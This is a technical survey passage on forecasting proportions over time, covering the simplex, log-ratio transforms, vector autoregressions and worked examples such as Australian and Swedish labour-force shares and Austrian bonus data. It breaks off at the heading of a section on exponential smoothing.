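# Forecasting proportions and probability vectors over time: log-ratio, state-space, Dirichlet and distribution-valued methods compared

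## Proportions that change over time and why ordinary forecasts of them fail

A composition is a list of non-negative numbers, called parts or shares, that add up to one. Examples include the market shares of rival brands, the shares of a country's electricity that come from each source, and the percentages that a poll reports for each party. A compositional time series is a record of the same composition over time, such as every month or year, and a forecast of it should also be a composition. In *Dirichlet ARMA models for compositional time series*, Zheng and Chen (2017) find such series in fields from geology to political science and attribute the main statistical difficulty to the condition that the parts sum to one.

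Market shares are the usual example. *Forecasting compositional time series* (Snyder, Ord and colleagues, 2017) uses the US car market from 1961 to 2013. Car brands have no natural order, so rearranging the columns in a table of their shares doesn't change the information it holds, and a forecaster has no reason to think that customers who leave one brand will go to the brand in the next column.

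Deaths by age also form a composition, but this one has an ordered support, meaning that its categories lie along a scale and their order matters. A life table applies one year's death rates to an imaginary population of 100,000 births to give the number of deaths at each age. *Forecasting age distribution of deaths across countries* (Shang and Haberman, 2025) studies such tables for 24 countries, with 111 age groups running from 0 to "110 and over". Dividing every entry by 100,000 turns a table into a composition with 111 parts. In the Australian tables, which cover 1921 to 2021, deaths in infancy decline and the peak of the distribution moves towards older ages. Car brands have no scale along which a peak could move like this. A histogram of stock-market returns also has an ordered support, because its parts are the fractions of days on which the return was in neighbouring ranges, such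 as −1% to 0 and 0 to 1%.

### The simplex and closure

The set of all compositions with D parts is the simplex:

S = { (x₁, x₂, …, x_D) : every part ≥ 0 and x₁ + x₂ + … + x_D = 1 }

The simplex is a line segment when there are two parts, since one share fixes the other, and a triangle when there are three. One part has everything at each corner of the triangle, and one part is zero along each edge. Authors differ on whether the simplex includes the edges. Bergman and Holmquist (2014), in *Poll of polls*, require every part to be strictly positive, while Shang and Haberman allow zeros. The choice matters for methods that take logarithms of the parts, because the logarithm of zero is undefined.

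Closure turns any list of positive numbers into a composition by dividing each number by their sum, which discards the total. Aitchison, whose work in the 1980s set up the modern treatment of compositions, illustrates this loss in *Compositional Data Analysis* with a planter outside his house. One evening the planter held water, soil and seed in the proportions 3/6, 2/6 and 1/6, and the next morning the proportions were 6/9, 2/9 and 1/9. Rain could have caused the change by raising the water from 18 to 36 kilos while the soil stayed at 12 and the seed at 6. Wind could also have caused it by blowing away half the soil and half the seed, leaving 18 kilos of water, 6 of soil and 3 of seed.

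If a brand sells 20 of the 100 cars sold in a market one year and 30 of 200 the next, its share falls from 0.20 to 0.15 even though its sales rise by half. Shares record only relative size, so anyone who also needs the sales figures must forecast the total separately.

### The standard forecasting tools

Four standard methods come up throughout the literature on compositional series, usually as a component of something larger.

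Simple exponential smoothing keeps a running level and moves it a fixed fraction of the way towards each new observation. As Weisstein, in *Exponential Smoothing*, writes the rule:

level(t) = α · x(t) + (1 − α) · level(t − 1)

Here x(t) is the newest observation and α is a number between 0 and 1. The forecast for the next period is the current level. If the previous level was 0.20, the new share is 0.30 and α is 0.3, the next forecast is 0.23. The latest observation has weight α, the one before it α(1 − α), and the one before that α(1 − α)², so the weights shrink with age but never reach zero. Extended versions add a trend and a seasonal pattern.

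A state-space model consists of hidden quantities that evolve over time, called states, and a measurement equation that connects them to the data. Exponential smoothing has an underlying model of this form. Its measurement equation is x(t) = level(t − 1) + e(t), where e(t) is a random error, and its state equation is level(t) = level(t − 1) + α · e(t). Substituting one into the other gives the smoothing rule above. According to OTexts' *8.5 Innovations state space models for exponential smoothing*, the state-space form produces the same point forecasts as the smoothing rule but also produces prediction intervals.

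An autoregressive moving average (ARMA) model predicts a series from its own past values, through the autoregressive terms, and from past forecast errors, through the moving-average terms. With one term of each kind, the model is x(t) = c + φ · x(t − 1) + e(t) + θ · e(t − 1), where e(t) is the forecast error at time t and c, φ and θ are constants to estimate.

A vector autoregression, or VAR, predicts several series at once from the past values of all of them. For two series and one lag it reads:

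x(t) = c₁ + a₁₁ · x(t − 1) + a₁₂ · y(t − 1) + e₁(t)

y(t) = c₂ + a₂₁ · x(t − 1) + a₂₂ · y(t − 1) + e₂(t)

To forecast one step ahead, the forecaster sets the errors to zero and puts in the latest data. To forecast two steps ahead, the forecaster uses the first forecast in place of the missing data. A VARMA model adds past errors to the right-hand side. This generality requires many coefficients. OTexts' *12.3 Vector autoregressions* gives the number in a VAR as K + pK² for K series and p lags, so five series with three lags need 80. A VAR with one lag on the 111 ages of a life table would need 12,432, but the Australian record from 1921 to 2021 contains only 11,211 numbers. Methods for deaths by age therefore have to compress the table before forecasting.

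### How these tools fail on shares

Take three brands and extend each one's recent history in a straight line.

| Period | Brand A | Brand B | Brand C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| 4 (forecast) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 (forecast) | 0.50 | 0.55 | −0.05 | 1.00 |

Brand C's forecast share reaches zero in period 4 and is negative in period 5. The shares still sum to one in every row, so checking the total would miss the error. An obvious fix is to replace −0.05 with zero and rescale the shares to sum to one, which gives about 0.476, 0.524 and 0. But Brand A's share then falls below 0.50, although its own record shows no decline, and Brand C's share is zero only because the fix replaced a negative value.

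Simple exponential smoothing keeps point forecasts between zero and one, because each is a weighted average of past shares, but its prediction intervals can extend outside that range. If the forecast for a small brand is 0.05 with a standard error of 0.04, the usual 95% interval runs from about −0.03 to 0.13. Koehler, Snyder and colleagues warn in *State Space Models for Market-Share Time Series* that both point forecasts and intervals from ordinary methods can leave the range. They also describe a complication peculiar to markets, where the list of parts changes as new brands appear and old ones fade away.

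Brunsdon and Smith (1998), in *The Time Series Analysis of Compositional Data*, recall work from the late 1970s that fitted separate time-series models to the Conservative share, the Labour share and the Conservative lead in British opinion polls. The models showed some gains from using past surveys, but they did not constrain the shares to lie between zero and one. They also treated each series on its own, although all three came from one vector of voting intentions.

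Forecasting each part separately can also produce forecasts that don't add up to one. Suppose the smoothed levels of three brands are 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, and the new observation is 0.40, 0.40 and 0.20. If every brand has the same α, the new levels still add up to one, because every part goes through the same linear rule and the weights in that rule add up to one. The straight lines in the table kept their sum for the same reason. But software that tunes each series separately might choose an α of 0.5 for the first brand and 0.2 for the second, giving forecasts of 0.45, 0.32 and 0.20, which add up to 0.97. Closure would bring the sum back to 1, but it would also raise the third brand's forecast to 0.206 even though its data had not changed.

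Another repair is to forecast all the parts except one and give the last part whatever remains. The forecasts then sum to one, but they can still be impossible. Forecasts of 0.50 for Brand A and 0.55 for Brand B leave −0.05 for Brand C, as before. Bergman and Holmquist reject this repair for polls, where the leftover category would typically be "other parties", because it hides the dependence between the shares without removing it. They also point out that a pollster asks one question, which party the respondent would vote for, while an analysis that treats each party alone proceeds as if the pollster had asked a separate yes-or-no question about each.

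The dependence has an exact form. Since x₁ + x₂ + x₃ is always 1, it never varies, and so its covariance with any single part is zero. Written out for the first part:

var(x₁) + cov(x₁, x₂) + cov(x₁, x₃) = 0

The variance is positive whenever the share moves, so at least one of the two covariances must be negative. With two parts, the correlation is exactly −1. With three parts that have equal variances and equal covariances, every correlation is −1/2, regardless of how the brands affect each other commercially. Aitchison traces the first warning about this kind of spurious correlation to Karl Pearson in 1897. Around 1960 the geologist Felix Chayes criticized interpreting correlations between the components of rocks as if the negative bias were absent, but according to Aitchison most scientists continued to ignore the problem.

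Because the shares sum to one, each row of their covariance matrix sums to zero, so the matrix is singular and has no inverse. The ordinary likelihood for a VAR or VARMA model with normal errors needs that inverse. With all the shares in the model, infinitely many sets of least-squares coefficients fit the data equally well, because the lagged shares add up to one and so duplicate the constant term. Leaving out one share removes the singularity but doesn't keep the forecasts between zero and one.

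These problems are worse when shares are small, trends are strong and horizons are long. Brunsdon and Smith apply their method to Australian data on people who are employed, unemployed or outside the labour force. Between February and June 1991, the unemployed share of the population moved only between 0.057 and 0.064, so a model of the raw shares would have been unlikely to produce forecasts outside the simplex over a few months.

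### Measured shares, estimated shares and stated probabilities

Proportion vectors that look alike can carry different amounts of measurement error. Car sales are counted almost in full, so their shares carry little, whereas poll shares are estimated from a sample of respondents. Bergman and Holmquist combine 218 Swedish polls with nine parts each, and most of the polls are based on 1,000 to 2,500 interviews. One of the parties sat just above the 4% threshold for seats in parliament. In a simple random sample of 1,000 people, the standard error of a 4% share is about 0.6 percentage points, so the party could appear to fall below the threshold and climb back even if no voter changed their mind. A state-space model suits such data because it can treat true opinion as the hidden state and each poll as that opinion plus sampling error.

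Other compositions consist of probabilities rather than measured shares. The Iowa Electronic Markets let traders buy contracts on election outcomes with real money. Iowa Now reported in September 2016 that a contract on Hillary Clinton winning the popular vote cost 67 cents and one on Donald Trump 33 cents. The vector (0.67, 0.33) represents each candidate's probability of winning the popular vote, not their expected share of it. It is a composition that changes from day to day. *Forecasting Compositional Time Series with Exponential Smoothing Methods* (Koehler, Snyder and colleagues, 2010) forecasts a series of this kind, the probabilities of four candidates for the 2008 Democratic nomination, alongside an ordinary measured proportion, the fraction of new US home loans with adjustable rates.

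### A distribution as the forecast, and doubt about the forecast

A composition has the same form as a probability distribution, so its spread can be mistaken for uncertainty about the forecast. Suppose a demographer forecasts the life table for 2040 as a list of 111 shares, each the probability of dying at a given age under that year's death rates. The shares are spread over many decades of life, but this spread doesn't show how sure the demographer is, because people would still die at different ages even if the demographer knew the 2040 table perfectly.

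The demographer's uncertainty about the table is separate from the spread of the distribution in it. To express that uncertainty, the demographer needs a range for each share or a probability distribution over whole compositions. *Constructing prediction intervals for the age distribution of deaths* (2025) covers such ranges, drawn around a forecast that is already a distribution. Either the spread or the uncertainty can be large while the other is small. A histogram of returns may be wide but easy to forecast because it barely changes from year to year. Two analysts may both predict market shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, while one would be surprised by an error of 0.02 and the other would find 0.10 unsurprising. Spread and uncertainty are easy to confuse when forecasting betting prices, because the forecaster is unsure about tomorrow's value of a number that is itself a probability.

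### Three ways to stay inside the simplex

The logarithm of a ratio between two shares can be any real number, so the most common approach forecasts these log-ratios with standard tools and converts the results back into shares. Another approach models the shares directly with a Dirichlet distribution, a standard probability distribution over compositions, whose mean depends on past values of the series. *Forecasting the Evolving Composition of Inbound Tourism Demand* (2026) applies such a model to the origins of tourists and cites as an advantage that the forecasts need no rescaling. Where the categories lie on a scale, a forecaster can instead treat the vector as a distribution on that scale and forecast its cumulative distribution function or quantile function.

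The approaches overlap more than their labels suggest. Zheng and Chen give the shares a Dirichlet distribution but use log-ratios to connect its parameters to past observations. They also point out that when the categories are ordered, cumulative logits could replace those log-ratios, so that the Dirichlet model accounts for the order.

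## Log-ratio coordinates and vector autoregression

Aitchison set out the log-ratio approach in a 1982 paper. Coenders, Egozcue and colleagues, in *40 years after Aitchison's article “The statistical analysis of compositional data”*, describe it as the foundation of modern compositional data analysis. Aitchison's paper also directly influenced forecasting. Smith had worked on the British poll models of the late 1970s, and Brunsdon and Smith recall that the solution to their problems became clear when Aitchison read his paper to the Royal Statistical Society.

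### The case for ratios

Pawlowsky-Glahn, Egozcue and Tolosana-Delgado (2011), in *Lecture Notes on Compositional Data Analysis*, start from a condition called scale invariance. Multiplying every part by the same positive number, as happens when percentages replace fractions, should not change any conclusion. For a quantity f computed from the parts, the condition is f(λx₁, …, λx_D) = f(x₁, …, x_D) for every positive λ. Choosing λ = 1/x_D gives:

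f(x₁, …, x_D) = f(x₁/x_D, x₂/x_D, …, 1)

The right-hand side contains only ratios, so if a composition carries no information about the total, every valid summary of it must be a function of ratios.

Logarithms make the ratios easier to work with. If Brand A sells twice as much as Brand B, the ratio of A to B is 2 and the ratio of B to A is 0.5, but their logarithms are 0.693 and −0.693, so swapping the brands only changes the sign.

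Aitchison's other main condition is subcompositional coherence. An analyst forms a subcomposition by leaving out some parts and rescaling the rest to sum to one. *The Mathematics of Compositional Analysis* quotes Aitchison's 1986 book for the requirement that two scientists, one with the full composition and one with a subcomposition, "should make the same inference about relations within the common parts".

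Correlations between raw shares can change greatly when some parts are left out. Kynčlová (2015), in *Methodological Contributions to Compositional Data Analysis*, divides 2013 employment in the European Union's member states into six sectors. Across the countries, the correlation between the industrial and public-sector shares is −0.43. Leaving out agriculture and the arts and rescaling the other four shares to sum to one changes it to −0.91. Each country's ratio of industrial to public-sector jobs does not change, because rescaling divides both shares by the same number.

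Bacon-Shone, Erb, Quinn and colleagues (2022), in *Aitchison's Compositional Data Analysis 40 Years On*, maintain that a method doesn't have to be exactly coherent, only close enough for practical purposes. On that view, coherence favours log-ratios but doesn't rule out every alternative. Coherence also matters less to a forecaster who always works with the same complete set of parts than to a geochemist whose laboratory measures different parts from one sample to the next.

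### Constant growth and straight lines

Log-ratios also have an advantage that is specific to time series. Suppose the quantity behind each part grows exponentially at its own constant rate, so that part i has size mᵢ(t) = mᵢ(0) · exp(λᵢt). The total is a sum of different exponentials and follows no simple curve, and neither do the shares. But the total cancels in a ratio of two shares:

ln(xᵢ(t) / xⱼ(t)) = ln(mᵢ(0) / mⱼ(0)) + (λᵢ − λⱼ) · t

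This is a straight line in t whose slope is the difference between the growth rates. Pawlowsky-Glahn and colleagues illustrate it with three species of bacteria that start at 82.7%, 16.5% and 0.8% of the total mass and grow at rates 1, 2 and 3.

| Time | Species 1 | Species 2 | Species 3 | ln(2/1) | ln(3/1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.827 | 0.165 | 0.008 | −1.61 | −4.64 |
| 1 | 0.620 | 0.336 | 0.044 | −0.61 | −2.64 |
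| 2 | 0.333 | 0.491 | 0.176 | 0.39 | −0.64 |
| 3 | 0.112 | 0.450 | 0.438 | 1.39 | 1.36 |
| 4 | 0.025 | 0.267 | 0.708 | 2.39 | 3.36 |
| 5 | 0.004 | 0.122 | 0.874 | 3.39 | 5.36 |

The share of species 2 triples and then falls below where it started, although its growth rate never changes. A forecaster who saw only its share at times 0, 1 and 2 would expect it to keep rising. The later fall can be predicted from the log-ratios at those same times, because the log-ratio of species 3 to species 2 rises at a constant rate throughout.

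The same method gives valid forecasts for the three-brand example, in which the straight-line method forecast a negative share. Between periods 1 and 3, the ratio of Brand C to Brand A fell from 0.30 to 0.10, and the ratio of Brand B to Brand A rose from 0.70 to 0.90. Continuing the average change in each log-ratio gives Brands A, B and C shares of 0.481, 0.491 and 0.028 in period 4 and 0.457, 0.528 and 0.015 in period 5. Brand C keeps shrinking but stays above zero. Brand A now loses share after holding steady at 0.50, because Brand B keeps gaining on it and Brand C has little share left to lose. Whether this is a better forecast for Brand A depends on whether the brands grow at steady relative rates.

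Log-ratios often don't follow straight lines over time. Pawlowsky-Glahn and colleagues also describe processes that are simple in ordinary quantities but curved in log-ratios. In one example, a radioactive isotope decays into a stable one while a third substance stays constant. Their starting masses are 1.0, 0.5 and 0.4 respectively, and the decay rate is 0.5 per unit of time. The log-ratio of the radioactive isotope to the constant substance falls in a straight line. The log-ratio of the stable isotope to the constant substance rises by 0.58 in the first unit of time and 0.24 in the second, because the stable isotope gains whatever the radioactive one loses, and that loss shrinks over time. Mixing two liquids also produces curves. Voters switching parties resemble the transfer between isotopes more than they resemble bacteria growing independently, so the argument based on independent growth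 is stronger for sales than for polls.

### Perturbation, powering and distance

Aitchison's successors turned these ideas into a geometry in which compositions can be added, stretched and measured. Writing C for closure, the operation that plays the part of addition is perturbation:

x ⊕ y = C(x₁y₁, x₂y₂, …, x_Dy_D)

Perturbation multiplies each part of a composition by its own factor and rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose brands A, B and C have shares of 0.50, 0.35 and 0.15, and Brand C's sales double while the others stay the same. The factors are 1, 1 and 2. The products 0.50, 0.35 and 0.30 add up to 1.15, so the new shares are 0.435, 0.304 and 0.261. The reverse operation, x ⊖ y, divides x by y part by part and then rescales, which gives the change from y to x.

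Powering takes the place of multiplication by a number:

α ⊙ x = C(x₁^α, x₂^α, …, x_D^α)

Powering by 2 squares every ratio between shares, so 0.50, 0.35 and 0.15 become 0.633, 0.310 and 0.057. Powering by 0 makes all the shares equal. In this notation, constant growth has the form of a straight line, x(t) = x(0) ⊕ (t ⊙ p), where p is the closure of exp(λ₁), …, exp(λ_D).

The Aitchison distance between two compositions compares the logarithm of each part relative to g(x), the geometric mean of all the parts:

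d(x, y) = √ Σᵢ [ ln(xᵢ/g(x)) − ln(yᵢ/g(y)) ]²

Pawlowsky-Glahn and colleagues compare the change from (5, 65, 30) to (10, 60, 30) per cent with the change from (50, 20, 30) to (55, 15, 30). The two are equal in ordinary distance, since each moves five points from one part to another. But the first change doubles the first part and the second raises it by a tenth, and the Aitchison distances are 0.60 and 0.28. The Aitchison distance suits someone who cares about relative change, while ordinary distance suits someone who will lose the same amount of money on every misplaced percentage point.

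### Three sets of coordinates

The additive log-ratio transform, or alr, divides every part by one reference part. With the last part as the reference, it is:

yᵢ = ln(xᵢ / x_D), for i = 1, …, D − 1

To return to shares, the forecaster takes exponentials, adds a 1 for the reference part and closes:

xᵢ = exp(yᵢ) / (1 + Σⱼ exp(yⱼ)) and x_D = 1 / (1 + Σⱼ exp(yⱼ))

Each alr coordinate is easy to read, but the axes are not perpendicular, so the ordinary distance between two alr vectors depends on which part is the reference. For example, the distance between (5, 65, 30) and (10, 60, 30) in alr coordinates is 1.04 with the first part as the reference, 0.78 with the second and 0.70 with the third.

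The centred log-ratio transform, or clr, divides by the geometric mean and so treats all the parts alike:

cᵢ = ln(xᵢ / g(x)), for i = 1, …, D, with inverse x = C(exp(c₁), …, exp(c_D))

The centered log-ratio transform preserves the Aitchison distance. But its D coordinates always add up to zero, so their covariance matrix is singular, and a VAR of all of them has the same problem as a VAR of all the shares.

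Egozcue, Pawlowsky-Glahn, Mateu-Figueras and colleagues (2003), in *Isometric Logratio Transformations for Compositional Data Analysis*, avoided both problems with the isometric log-ratio transform, or ilr. It gives D − 1 coordinates on perpendicular axes. There are infinitely many ways to place the axes, just as there are infinitely many ways to rotate a sheet of graph paper. Kynčlová uses a version in which each coordinate compares a part with the geometric mean of the parts after it:

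zⱼ = √((D − j)/(D − j + 1)) · ln( xⱼ / g(xⱼ₊₁, …, x_D) ), for j = 1, …, D − 1

The square root puts all the coordinates on the same scale. With three parts, the formula and its inverse become:

z₁ = √(2/3) · ln(x₁ / √(x₂x₃)) and z₂ = √(1/2) · ln(x₂ / x₃)

x = C( exp(√(2/3) z₁), exp(−z₁/√6 + z₂/√2), exp(−z₁/√6 − z₂/√2) )

Here is the composition (0.50, 0.35, 0.15) in each system. Its geometric mean is 0.297.

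| Transform | Coordinates | Exponentials on the way back | Shares after closure |
|---|---|---|---|
| alr, third part as reference | 1.204, 0.847 | 3.333, 2.333, 1 | 0.50, 0.35, 0.15 |
| clr | 0.520, 0.164, −0.684 | 1.682, 1.178, 0.505 | 0.50, 0.35, 0.15 |
| ilr | 0.637, 0.599 | 1.682, 1.178, 0.505 | 0.50, 0.35, 0.15 |

All three transforms need strictly positive shares.

### Fitting the VAR and returning to shares

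The forecaster first transforms every observation into D − 1 coordinates, then applies ordinary multivariate time-series analysis. If the coordinates drift, the forecaster can model their changes instead of their levels. Monthly data usually also need a seasonal term.

The next choice is the number of lags, p. More lags always fit the past at least as well, so forecasters use a criterion that charges for each extra coefficient. A common one is the Akaike information criterion:

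AIC(p) = ln |Σ̂(p)| + 2pK²/n

Here |Σ̂(p)| is the determinant of the estimated error covariance matrix, K is the number of coordinates and n is the number of observations. The forecaster picks the p with the lowest criterion value, then estimates the coefficients by least squares, one equation at a time. If every equation has the same explanatory variables, ignoring the correlation between the errors does not make the estimates less precise.

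Suppose the latest shares are 0.50, 0.35 and 0.15, and the fitted one-lag model for the alr coordinates is:

y₁(t) = 0.1 + 0.8 · y₁(t − 1) + 0.1 · y₂(t − 1)

y₂(t) = 0.2 + 0.2 · y₁(t − 1) + 0.6 · y₂(t − 1)

The latest coordinates are 1.204 and 0.847, so the forecasts are 1.148 and 0.949. Their exponentials are 3.152 and 2.583. Adding 1 for Brand C and closing gives shares of 0.468, 0.384 and 0.148. For the following period, the forecaster puts 1.148 and 0.949 back into the equations, gets 1.113 and 0.999, and converts them to 0.450, 0.402 and 0.148. The iteration takes place entirely in log-ratios, and only the results go through the inverse transform. (This plain inverse does not give the mean of the future shares, although the difference is small when the errors are small.)

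Intervals need one more step. If the errors are normal, a 95% region for the future coordinates is an ellipse, or its equivalent in more dimensions:

(ŷ − y)′ Σ(h)⁻¹ (ŷ − y) ≤ q

Here ŷ is the forecast h steps ahead, Σ(h) is its error covariance matrix, and q is the 95% point of the chi-squared distribution with D − 1 degrees of freedom, which is 5.99 for three parts. Applying the inverse transform to each point of the ellipse gives a region inside the simplex. This region is generally lopsided, because a small share has more room to rise than to fall.

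### Why the reference part doesn't matter

Someone has to choose the reference for the alr, and a forecast that depended on that choice would be hard to defend. For an unrestricted VAR it does not, and the proof is short. Take three parts with Brand C as the reference, so that y₁ = ln(A/C) and y₂ = ln(B/C). With Brand B as the reference the coordinates are w₁ = ln(A/B) and w₂ = ln(C/B). Since ln(A/B) = ln(A/C) − ln(B/C), the new coordinates are:

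w₁ = y₁ − y₂ and w₂ = −y₂

In matrix form this is w = Zy, where Z has rows (1, −1) and (0, −1). The entries of Z are the same at every date and for every data set, and Z has an inverse. Now take a VAR in the old coordinates, y(t) = c + A · y(t − 1) + e(t), and multiply both sides by Z:

w(t) = Zc + (ZAZ⁻¹) · w(t − 1) + Z · e(t)

This is also a VAR with one lag, with constant Zc, coefficient matrix ZAZ⁻¹ and error covariance matrix ZΣZ′. Each VAR in one set of coordinates therefore corresponds to exactly one VAR in the other, and both describe the same behaviour of the shares. The least-squares estimates correspond in the same way, because the lagged w's are invertible combinations of the lagged y's, so the two regressions can produce the same fitted values after conversion. The forecasts satisfy ŵ = Zŷ, and applying each set's inverse transform gives the same shares.

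The numerical example confirms it. Converting its coefficients gives:

w₁(t) = −0.1 + 0.6 · w₁(t − 1) − 0.1 · w₂(t − 1)

w₂(t) = −0.2 − 0.2 · w₁(t − 1) + 0.8 · w₂(t − 1)

The latest coordinates are now 0.357 and −0.847, and the forecasts are 0.199 and −0.949. Exponentiating the forecasts gives 1.220 for Brand A and 0.387 for Brand C, with 1 for Brand B. Dividing each value by their sum gives shares of 0.468 for Brand A, 0.384 for Brand B and 0.148 for Brand C, as before.

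The argument works for any number of parts and lags. Brunsdon and Smith state it for VARMA models, whose moving-average matrices change in the same way as the autoregressive ones, and note that a stationary model stays stationary. The argument also covers ilr coordinates, because a fixed invertible matrix connects them to the alr. Minimizing the AIC gives the same number of lags in either coordinate system, since changing coordinates adds the same constant to the AIC for every p. But the argument fails if a forecaster fixes some entries of the coefficient matrices at zero, because the matrices must be free to change with the coordinates.

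The converted equations also show that a VAR of log-ratios lacks the coherence across subsets that motivated log-ratios. Today's ratio of A to B does not depend on Brand C, but its forecast can, because the equation for ln(A/B) includes the past of ln(C/B). An analyst with data only on Brands A and B could not use that term and would generally arrive at a different forecast. Including it is often desirable, since Brand C's history may improve the forecast.

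### The Australian labour force

Brunsdon and Smith fitted their model to 156 months of the Australian labour-force data, from February 1978 to January 1991, and forecast the next six months. They used people outside the labour force as the reference group, so the two coordinates were the log-ratios of employed and unemployed people to that group.

Both coordinates drifted and had a yearly pattern. Brunsdon and Smith therefore took month-to-month changes and subtracted the change for the same month a year earlier. They then fitted a model with one autoregressive lag, one moving-average lag and a further moving-average term at twelve months. The cross effects, which separate models of the two series would have missed, were substantial. An unusually large rise in the employed log-ratio predicted a fall in the unemployed log-ratio a month later, with a coefficient of −1.18 and a standard error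 of 0.28.

| 1991 | Employed, actual | Employed, forecast | Unemployed, actual | Unemployed, forecast | In 95% region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | 0.57695 | 0.57902 | 0.06055 | 0.06054 | Yes |
| March | 0.57666 | 0.58471 | 0.06138 | 0.05851 | No |
| April | 0.57619 | 0.58269 | 0.06366 | 0.05675 | Yes |
| May | 0.57457 | 0.58192 | 0.06030 | 0.05656 | Yes |
| June | 0.57213 | 0.58107 | 0.05666 | 0.05503 | Yes |
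| July | 0.56459 | 0.58135 | 0.05938 | 0.05495 | No |

The share outside the labour force is the remainder. (For March the published forecast of that share is 0.36196, which repeats the actual value and makes the three forecasts add up to 1.005. The inverse transform can't produce such a total, so this is probably a misprint for 0.35678.)

The March figure fell just outside its region. July's did too, but its "actual" value was an official prediction, because the real figure was not yet available. Brunsdon and Smith count this in the model's favour, since the method had picked out the one entry that was not a measurement. But the model put employment too high in all six months, and the gap had already reached 0.9 percentage points in June, so a measured July figure might also have fallen outside the region.

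Excluding July, one of the five months falls outside its 95% region. Perfectly calibrated regions would miss at least once in five independent months about 23% of the time, so the result is only weak evidence against the model. Brunsdon and Smith report no competing forecasts, so it is hard to count the result in the model's favour. They also repeated the forecasts with official seasonally adjusted figures. The regions did slightly worse, and the model, to their surprise, still needed a seasonal term.

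The invariance proof applies to an unrestricted model, but Brunsdon and Smith forecast with a slightly restricted one. To save parameters, they fixed near-zero coefficients at zero, including every off-diagonal entry of the two moving-average matrices. With another reference component, those off-diagonal entries would generally not have been zero.

### The Swedish labour force

In *Compositional Time Series*, Bergman (2008) applied ilr coordinates to the same three groups in Sweden and compared three ways of handling change over time. All the models used data from January 1994 to December 2003 and forecast the following 15 months. Bergman left out earlier data because employment had fallen sharply in the crisis of the early 1990s, and a VAR with constant coefficients cannot represent such a break.

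The first model was a VAR of the ilr coordinates themselves, with four lags and seasonal terms. The second used the change from the previous month, x(t) ⊖ x(t − 1), with three lags and seasonal terms. The third used the change from the same month a year earlier, x(t) ⊖ x(t − 12), with three lags. Bergman measured the errors in Aitchison distance.

| Series in the VAR | Mean distance | Mean squared distance |
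|---|---|---|
| Levels | 0.0560 | 0.0038 |
| Monthly changes | 0.0571 | 0.0036 |
| Yearly changes | 0.1234 | 0.0233 |

The model of yearly changes did far worse than the others. For February 2004 it forecast 3.4% unemployed, while the survey estimate was 4.6%. The other two models were about equally accurate, but Bergman preferred the one in levels because its prediction regions were much narrower at longer horizons. The month-by-month table seems to list the forecasts from monthly changes one month late, since it puts the July peak in employment in August, so the average errors are a better guide. Like the Australian study, this comparison includes only log-ratio models, so it cannot show whether they forecast better than models of raw shares.

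Bergman also found the fitted coefficients hard to interpret, because an ilr coordinate may compare one part with a geometric mean of several others. This difficulty does not affect the forecasts, since any other choice of axes would lead to the same shares.

### Paper production and metal-industry bonuses

Kynčlová, Filzmoser and Hron (2015), in *Modeling Compositional Time Series with Vector Autoregressive Models*, compared log-ratio VARs with VARs fitted to the raw shares. Their first example is the monthly split of European paper production between Austria, the rest of the eurozone and the rest of Europe, from May 2004 to December 2009. They fitted one-lag VARs with seasonal terms to the data up to November 2009 and forecast December. For the raw shares, they left out each part in turn and computed it as the remainder. They report that the three raw-share models gave three different forecasts,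 while the log-ratio model gave the same forecast whichever coordinates they used.

The result for the log-ratios follows from the proof above. The result for the raw shares is puzzling, because a similar proof applies to them. Suppose the equation for Austria's share uses the lagged shares of Austria and the rest of the eurozone:

x₁(t) = c + a · x₁(t − 1) + b · x₂(t − 1) + e(t)

Replacing x₂ with 1 − x₁ − x₃ gives an equation that uses the rest of Europe instead:

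x₁(t) = (c + b) + (a − b) · x₁(t − 1) − b · x₃(t − 1) + e(t)

The constant and the coefficients have changed, but the fitted values have not. A raw VAR with a constant, the same lags in every equation and no restrictions therefore gives the same forecasts whichever share the forecaster leaves out. The paper's own tests are consistent with this. In the two equations above, testing whether x₂ helps to predict x₁ and testing whether x₃ does are both tests of whether b is zero, and Kynčlová's thesis, which reprints the paper, reports a p-value of 0.387 for both. The paper does not print the conflicting forecasts, so their cause is unclear, but an extra restriction or a difference in how the software treated each model could have produced them. Since dependence on the omitted share isn't a general defect of raw VARs, the better argument against them is that their forecasts can be negative or exceed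 one.

In the other example, the total matters. Kynčlová and colleagues took monthly gross bonuses in Austrian metal production, in thousands of euros, for white-collar workers, blue-collar workers, commercial apprentices and industrial apprentices. The four parts gave three ilr coordinates. Because closure would discard the total, they added the logarithm of total bonuses as a fourth variable in the same VAR, which lets the total and the shares influence each other. To forecast amounts in euros, they converted the forecast coordinates into shares and multiplied them by the exponential of the forecast log total.

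They compared the log-ratio model with a VAR of the four raw amounts, using one lag and seasonal terms in both. Over 24 months of forecasts, the root mean squared error was 167.02 for the log-ratio model and 170.94 for the raw one. This 2.3% gain is small and comes from one series and one forecast period. The error measure also adds up squared errors in euros across the groups, so it depends almost entirely on the white-collar and blue-collar bonuses, which are far larger than the apprentices', and barely reflects how well a model forecasts the apprentices' shares. The dates are also unclear, because the paper describes data that end in November 2010 but forecasts that run to November 2011.

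Including the total affected the conclusions about which groups help to predict the others. Kynčlová and colleagues tested for Granger causality, which means that the past of one variable improves forecasts of another. The relative size of the industrial apprentices' bonuses helped to predict the remaining coordinates and the total (p = 0.043), but the effect was no longer significant when they left the total out of the test. With four groups to try, a single p-value just under 0.05 is weak evidence, but the example shows that a group's share may help to predict the total.

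### How the number of parameters grows

A VAR with p lags, fitted to D − 1 coordinates instead of D shares, has (D − 1) + p(D − 1)² coefficients, not counting seasonal terms or error variances. With three parts, that is 6 coefficients for one lag and 18 for four. The published examples all have three or four parts, so the number of coefficients stays manageable.

| Parts | One lag | Four lags | Coefficients per equation, four lags |
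|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 18 | 9 |
| 5 | 20 | 68 | 17 |
| 10 | 90 | 333 | 37 |
| 20 | 380 | 1,463 | 77 |
| 111 | 12,210 | 48,510 | 441 |

The yearly record of US car sales from 1961 to 2013 has 53 observations. With ten brands and four lags, each equation would have 37 coefficients to estimate from the 49 years that have a complete set of lags. With twenty brands, each equation would have more coefficients than years, and least squares would have no unique solution. Log-ratios barely reduce the number of coefficients, since they remove only one series from the system. For the 111 ages of a life table, they lower the total across all equations with one lag from 12,432 to 12,210.

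## Exponential smoothing and state-space models of log-ratios

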